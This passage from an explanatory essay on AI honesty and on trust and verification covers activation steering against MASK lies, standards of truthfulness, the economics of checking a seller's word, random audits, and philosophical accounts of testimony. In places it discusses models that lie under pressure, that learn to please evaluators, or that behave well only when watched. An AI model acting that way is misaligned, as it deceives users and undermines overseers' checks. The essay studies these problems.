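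Some experiments change a model's internal activity instead of only reading it. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) recorded how seven small models' activity differed between prompts designed to draw out honest and dishonest behaviour. They then added that difference to the models' activity during MASK questions, most strongly in the middle layers. The honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.8 to 38.0. When they changed only one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, its score fell from 27.0 to 24.4. So something in a model's internal activity affects how often it contradicts itself under pressure. But the researchers used MASK to judge whether the change had worked, so this evidence shows no more about what the model believes than a test of behaviour does.

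LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to build AI that is honest by design. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and would not try to please anyone, which would remove one motive for lying. It would build explanations of the data it is given and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to such systems too, since a system without goals can still learn to predict an evaluator's verdict if its training rewards it for matching that verdict.

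### A standard of truthfulness

It is hard to establish what an AI system believes, so regulators might do better to ask whether what it says is true, as Evans and colleagues argued in 2021. To show that a person lied, a court has to consider what he believed and intended. People disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all, but they can often check whether a system's statement is true without settling that. Requiring only honesty would also allow a system to state convenient falsehoods if it had come to believe them.

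Nobody can expect a system to be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A medical chatbot would breach this standard by recommending a dangerous dose that any textbook warns against, even if it "believed" the dose was safe, but not by repeating what every expert thought until last week.

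This standard would cover most of the lies that MASK detects, since they are false statements about well-documented facts. It would need additional rules to cover misleading truths, and it requires a body to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues recognised that such a body could make mistakes or fall under political control. The body also couldn't decide what is true about the subtle fault in the code until somebody found it.

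Howard and Laskowski's account of honesty would suggest that tests start with the rules of each activity, if a program can be entrusted with rules at all. A chatbot breaks no rule by including falsehoods in a villain's speech for a play, but it does break one by including them in medical advice. A single standard of truthfulness needs exceptions for cases like the play, but an account based on rules doesn't.

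But rules can weaken. Laskowski's example is empty campaign promises, which the public has come to accept. People are still forming their expectations of chatbots. If they get used to chatbots telling them falsehoods, then by Laskowski's reasoning those falsehoods might stop being dishonest. They would still breach the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed.

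## Taking someone's word or checking it

Before she pays, the buyer has to decide whether to take the seller's word that the kettle works. She can decide sensibly without settling whether he is honest, as long as she has a rough idea of how likely his claim is to be true, what she would lose if it were false, and how hard it would be to check.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a repairer at the next stall, who is never wrong, will test the kettle for £6. If the buyer takes a faulty kettle home, it will trip the power overnight and spoil £100 worth of food in her freezer. Let p be the probability that the seller's claim is true, L the loss if it is false, and c the cost of the check.

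If she relies on the seller, she loses L with probability 1 − p, which averages out at (1 − p)L. If she has the kettle tested, she pays c whatever the result, and leaves a faulty kettle on the stall. She should therefore check when

(1 − p)L > c

With L = 100 and c = 6, a buyer who is 90% sure of the seller's word would lose £10 on average by relying on it, so she should pay for the test. A buyer who is 97% sure would lose only £3 on average, so she should rely on him. The break-even point is 1 − c/L, or 0.94. If the possible loss were £1,000, it would rise to 0.994. (In the Rely-or-Verify game, the same reasoning gives a break-even point of two-thirds.)

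Most checks miss some false statements. A check that catches a share q of them saves only q(1 − p)L on average. If the repairer finds half of all faults, the buyer who is 90% sure of the seller's word saves £5 on average from his test, which costs her £6, so it is no longer worth buying. Watching the seller's face is free, but people who rely on it miss about half of all lies and doubt many true statements.

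The probability p covers honest mistakes as well as lies, so a buyer may want a test even if she is sure the seller is sincere.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- The buyer cares only about her average loss. If losing £100 would leave her unable to pay the rent, she should check more readily.
- The check doesn't change what the seller does, or what he thinks of her.
- The result matters only for this purchase.
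- Her estimate of p is accurate.
- She will buy the kettle unless a check shows that it is faulty.

The last assumption fails for the buyer who was swindled by another trader and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the seller is telling the truth. If a working kettle is worth £20 more to her than its price, a £6 test would give her a 20% chance of gaining £20, which is worth only £4 on average. Her best choice is to walk away, but then she never finds out whether she was right about him.

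### Evidence that goes out of date

A buyer who always relies has a similar problem. Suppose she opens a second-hand shop and buys a kettle every month from the same seller, who always tells her it is electrically safe. She can't tell by using it, because an unsafe kettle still boils water, but unsafe kettles cost her £100 each on average through rare accidents. From his past record she is 97% sure of his word, so under the rule she should rely on him. If she applies the rule this way every month, she will never check again, and her evidence about him will get older. Most of the language models in Chen's survival game also checked their teammates much less after a run of right answers.

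Say there is a 1% chance each month that the seller changes for good, from someone whose word is good 97% of the time to someone whose word is good half the time. After n months without a check, her estimate should be

p = 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.99ⁿ

After seven months her estimate falls just below 0.94, and she should have a kettle tested. A good result brings it back to 0.95, which is high enough for about three months. But if she keeps using 0.97 because it was once correct, she will go on relying on him however much he has changed.

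She could instead have one kettle in five tested, chosen at random, for an average of £1.20 a month. If the seller began lying about every kettle, she would have a 93% chance of catching him within a year. He can't tell which kettles she will test, so he can't save his good ones for the tests, and the results are a fair guide to the kettles she doesn't test.

Random audits also give him a reason to be truthful. Suppose he gains £10 by passing off an unsafe kettle and loses £90 in future business if she catches him. If she tests a share f of the kettles, he gains on average by lying only when 10(1 − f) is more than 90f, which means f is below one in ten. If she tests one in five, he does better to tell the truth. O'Neill writes that systems of accountability generally serve the same two functions, giving professionals an incentive to behave well and outsiders evidence about whom to trust.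 For example, a company's managers know that there will be trouble if the auditors qualify the accounts, and investors may avoid a company without a clean audit.

The two functions can interfere with each other, because a clean record under audit shows how the seller behaves when the buyer might catch him, and is weaker evidence of what he would do if she stopped checking. Occasional audits also won't deter a patient seller who is waiting for a big opportunity. If one lie would earn him £1,000 and he had only £90 of business to lose, she would have to check more than nine deals in ten to make lying unprofitable. She should therefore check large deals more often than small ones, even if every small deal has gone well.

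### Whether checking drives out trust

Annette Baier and the economist Partha Dasgupta both held that trusting people means leaving them some freedom to let you down. You can reduce the risk by monitoring them, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their point, beyond some threshold you trust people less the more you monitor them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting someone to drive the car straight home after work, then secretly following them. It seems wrong to say you still trust them if you do that.

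The same article replies that a negligible amount of monitoring does no harm, and that some precautions are compatible with trust. If you lend your teenager the car for a summer job, you can buy extra insurance and still trust them. Insurance limits the damage if things go wrong, whereas following the car is meant to stop your teenager from letting you down.

Precautions of the first kind can even let a buyer trust a seller she would otherwise have checked. If a guarantee would repay half of her £100 loss, her break-even point falls from 0.94 to 0.88, so she no longer needs to have the kettle tested if she is 90% sure of the seller.

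The reason for checking also matters. When a club has its accounts audited every year, the audit implies no judgment of the current treasurer. But if a member demanded an audit the week after a friend took over as treasurer, the friend could reasonably feel insulted.

Such insults are one drawback of checking. In *The Value of Trust*, the opening chapter of his book, Simpson (2023) lists the practical savings that trust brings. People who rely on threats must pay for "guard labour", the work of watching and punishing others, which produces nothing. But he also thinks that trusting people shows respect for them, and that something is lost when you control them instead, even if control works better. The buyer could try to include this in her calculation. If she would pay £10 to avoid offending the seller, a check costs her £16 in total, and she should rely on him whenever she is more than 84%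 sure. Simpson would object that a complete egoist could do the same calculation. He thinks an egoist can see that trust is useful but misses part of its value, because she isn't attached to the people she deals with.

Experiments can test whether monitoring makes people trust less in practice. Schweitzer and Ho (2005), in *Trust but Verify*, had 210 people play 15 rounds of a trust game with the same anonymous partner. Frequent monitoring increased what they call trust behaviour. When players knew in advance which rounds would be monitored, trust behaviour was higher in those rounds but lower overall. Decision Science News' *Trust has a substitute?* quotes their description of monitoring as "a substitute for trust". This is sensible, since you can hand money to someone you are watching without trusting them.

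Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang's later paper *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (2018) reports a series of experiments that separated the behaviour of the two players. In the first, with 80 pairs, the truster could pass up to five points to the trustee. The experimenters quadrupled whatever was passed, and the trustee decided how much to give back. The truster found out what the trustee had done in only some of the rounds, on average 40% or 80% of them. In half the pairs, the trustee knew beforehand which rounds these would be. In the second experiment, all checks were announced beforehand. As in the 2006 experiment on lies, the truster could keep $6 (here in Singapore dollars) or pass it on, which tripled it, but this time the trustee could only split the money equally or keep it all.

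| With announced checks | Monitored rounds | Unmonitored rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: trustee cooperated | 88% | 35% |
| First experiment: truster passed points | 94% | 83% |
| Second experiment: trustee chose to split the money | 82% | 23% |
| Second experiment: truster passed the money | 75% | 57% |

Trustees took advantage of the unmonitored rounds far more than trusters expected. In the second experiment, passing the money paid off only if the trustee would split it at least two-thirds of the time. Trustees split it less often than that in unmonitored rounds, so trusters lost money on average. The figures for the second experiment are for the group that simply played the game.

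Another group in that experiment had to predict the trustee's choice and earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. They were wrong in 45% of unmonitored rounds, and 83% of those mistakes were too optimistic. Each time trusters saw the trustee share in a monitored round, they became about four percentage points more likely to pass money in an unmonitored one. In a third experiment, trusters who could also watch how trustees in other pairs behaved still passed money in 60% of rounds, compared with 56% for those who couldn't.

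Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trusters mistook compliance for trustworthiness. When nearly everyone behaves well under observation, you learn little about someone by seeing them do so. Participants in the 2005 study seem to have understood this better, since good behaviour raised their trust less when the check was announced than when it was unannounced. The two studies may be compatible if people discount good behaviour in announced checks, but not by enough.

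Unannounced checks worked somewhat better than announced ones in the first of the later experiments. With checks in 40% of rounds, trustees cooperated 71% of the time if they couldn't tell which rounds the truster would see, and 61% if they could. With checks in 80% of rounds, the figures were 83% and 75%. Each group had only about twenty pairs, so these differences may be due to chance.

One result does fit the idea that monitoring drives out trust. When checks were unannounced, trusters passed points in 94% of rounds if they saw 40% of the results, but in only 80% of rounds if they saw 80% of them. When checks were announced, trusters instead passed points more often if checks were frequent, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

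These results don't refute Baier, because her worry is about people who choose to check. The experimenters alone decided when to monitor, so a trustee had no reason to take a check as a sign of the truster's suspicion.

### What someone's word adds

Philosophers disagree about what reason the buyer has to believe the seller when she takes his word. On *evidential* views, which go back to David Hume, his word counts only as far as she has evidence that it is reliable, such as his record or what she knows about traders. Others follow Thomas Reid in thinking that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. On *assurance* views, his telling her can also give her a different kind of reason to believe him.

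Faulkner (2020) explains in *Testimony and Trust* how the philosopher Richard Moran developed such a view from an example of Paul Grice's. You could show Mr X a photograph of his wife and Mr Y being too familiar with each other, or draw him a picture of it. The photograph would be evidence even if he found it lying around. The drawing gives him no reason to believe anything until he sees that you intend him to believe what it shows, and treats that intention as a reason to believe it.

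Other people's wishes aren't usually reasons to believe things, so Moran adds that a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he tells you. Edward Hinchman similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust. But liars appear to take responsibility too, and Faulkner thinks trust supplies the missing reason to believe the speaker. When the buyer trusts the seller, she thinks well of him, and so presumes that he will tell her the truth because she is depending on him. This presumption isn't a belief, and up to a point she can keep it without evidence, or even against the evidence.

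A trusted liar shows how the two views differ. Imagine two sellers who have each given nine good reports out of ten. Each tells a buyer that his kettle works, and she trusts them both. One believes what he says, but the other knows that his kettle's element has burnt out.

| | Her belief in the honest seller's word | Her belief in the liar's word |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential view | Justified, if his record is good enough | Equally justified, but false |
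| Faulkner's assurance view | Reasonable and justified | Reasonable but unjustified |

On the evidential view, she reasoned equally well both times and was unlucky with the liar. Faulkner thinks the honest seller's assurance justifies her belief in a way that the liar's empty assurance can't. He uses "justified" more strictly than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where trust in a liar can be justified.

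Faulkner's distinction is real, but the buyer can't use it to decide which kettle to have tested, because the two sellers look the same to her. It is more useful afterwards for explaining why the liar has betrayed her, when a faulty thermometer could not have. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, describes a bystander on a train platform who overhears someone lie to another person about a sign in a foreign language. The bystander may rely on the lie and suffer as much as the person it was told to, but he isn't in the same position to complain.

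But having a right to complain may not give you any extra reason to believe what you're told. In a case from Jennifer Lackey, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern, and Earl overhears. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben's reliability, and Lackey thinks they have equally good reason to believe him. An assurance theorist can reply that Kate can expect Ben to be careful because she is relying on him, but Earl can't because Ben doesn't know he is there.

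Nickel accepts that this answers Lackey, but denies that trust always involves such an expectation. In one of his cases, hotel owners post on a travel site that hardly anyone believes. Chung hears from friends that one owner is honest, trusts what she says about her prices, and would resent it if she were lying. Yet he can't suppose that people's reliance on her is her reason for being truthful, since she has every reason to think that they don't rely on her.

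The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection to Moran and Hinchman, from Sanford Goldberg. If your teenager promises to be home by midnight, you can hold them to the promise, but you may have no grounds to believe they will keep it. In the same way, the buyer can hold the seller responsible for what he told her about the kettle without any reason to think he took care over it.

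The evidential view seems right about how to decide whether to check. A seller who says "I give you my word" may well be more reliable than one who mumbles that the kettle is probably fine. But how much more reliable depends on how often people who give their word turn out to be right, and the buyer needs evidence about that. Faulkner can fairly reply that reliable sellers are reliable largely because they have taken responsibility for telling the truth. In that case, the buyer has good reason to look for signs that this seller has done so, such as a written guarantee.

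### Trusting the right people

A buyer can lose money by trusting too much or too little. Suppose the seller's word is good 90% of the time, but she thinks it is good 97% of the time. She will rely on him and lose £10 on average, when she could have paid £6 for a test. If his word is good 97% of the time but she thinks it is good only 90% of the time, she will pay £6 to avoid an average loss of £3. Persuading her to trust him more would help her in the second case and harm her in the first.

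In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects the aim of increasing trust, because some people, such as those who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, needed less of it. She writes, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Checks should therefore help people tell who is trustworthy.

In her lecture on audit, O'Neill argues that many official checks gave the public information it couldn't use. Doctors had to give patients long consent forms that many of them couldn't understand, when a short and honest explanation might have earned more trust. School league tables were easier to follow, but some of them counted exam passes as if every subject were equally hard. Institutions had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability, while polls generally showed trust falling. O'Neill accepts that some of the distrust was a response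 to real malpractice. By her own distinction between trust and trustworthiness, the polls can't show that the checks made doctors or teachers any worse, but they do suggest that the checks failed to raise trust.

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops a warning from O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who know their every word will be public may "massage the truth". Nguyen adds that experts often can't explain their real reasons to outsiders. A paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent help, without being able to say exactly what gave it away. If experts must justify everything to the public, they may respond in three ways:

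- **Deception.** They act on their real reasons and invent others for the record. A doctor might follow her instincts, then fill in the form with whatever fits the official criteria.
- **Limitation.** They do only what they can justify publicly. When members of Congress judged America's National Endowment for the Arts by box-office returns, it had a reason to avoid funding plays that wouldn't sell, however good they were.
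- **Guidance.** They start to pursue the public measure for its own sake. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would look as if it were failing.

These effects contradict the assumption that checking on people doesn't change their behaviour. In the first case, the check makes the doctor less honest, at least on paper, although she may treat her patients as well as before. *Glass Hospitals* also separates trust in medical experts from any general norm of transparency. It argues that discretion is important in healthy relations of trust, though it doesn't suggest that doctors should deceive anyone.

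Nguyen mostly chose examples of crude measures to show transparency at its most intrusive. A better measure would do less damage. He would keep public scrutiny because experts can be corrupt or biased. He thinks it is most justified when the people being checked are likely to be corrupt and those checking them are careful and well-intentioned.

Other experts can check an expert's work better than the public can. One philosophy department might send its students' essays to a philosopher elsewhere to be marked. But as Nguyen points out, this won't satisfy a state legislator who suspects that all philosophy is nonsense, because he would have to trust the second philosopher. The buyer at the flea market also has to take the repairer's word about the test. The test may still be worth £6 to her, since he knows more about kettles than she does and, unlike the seller, earns the same whether or not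 she buys the kettle.
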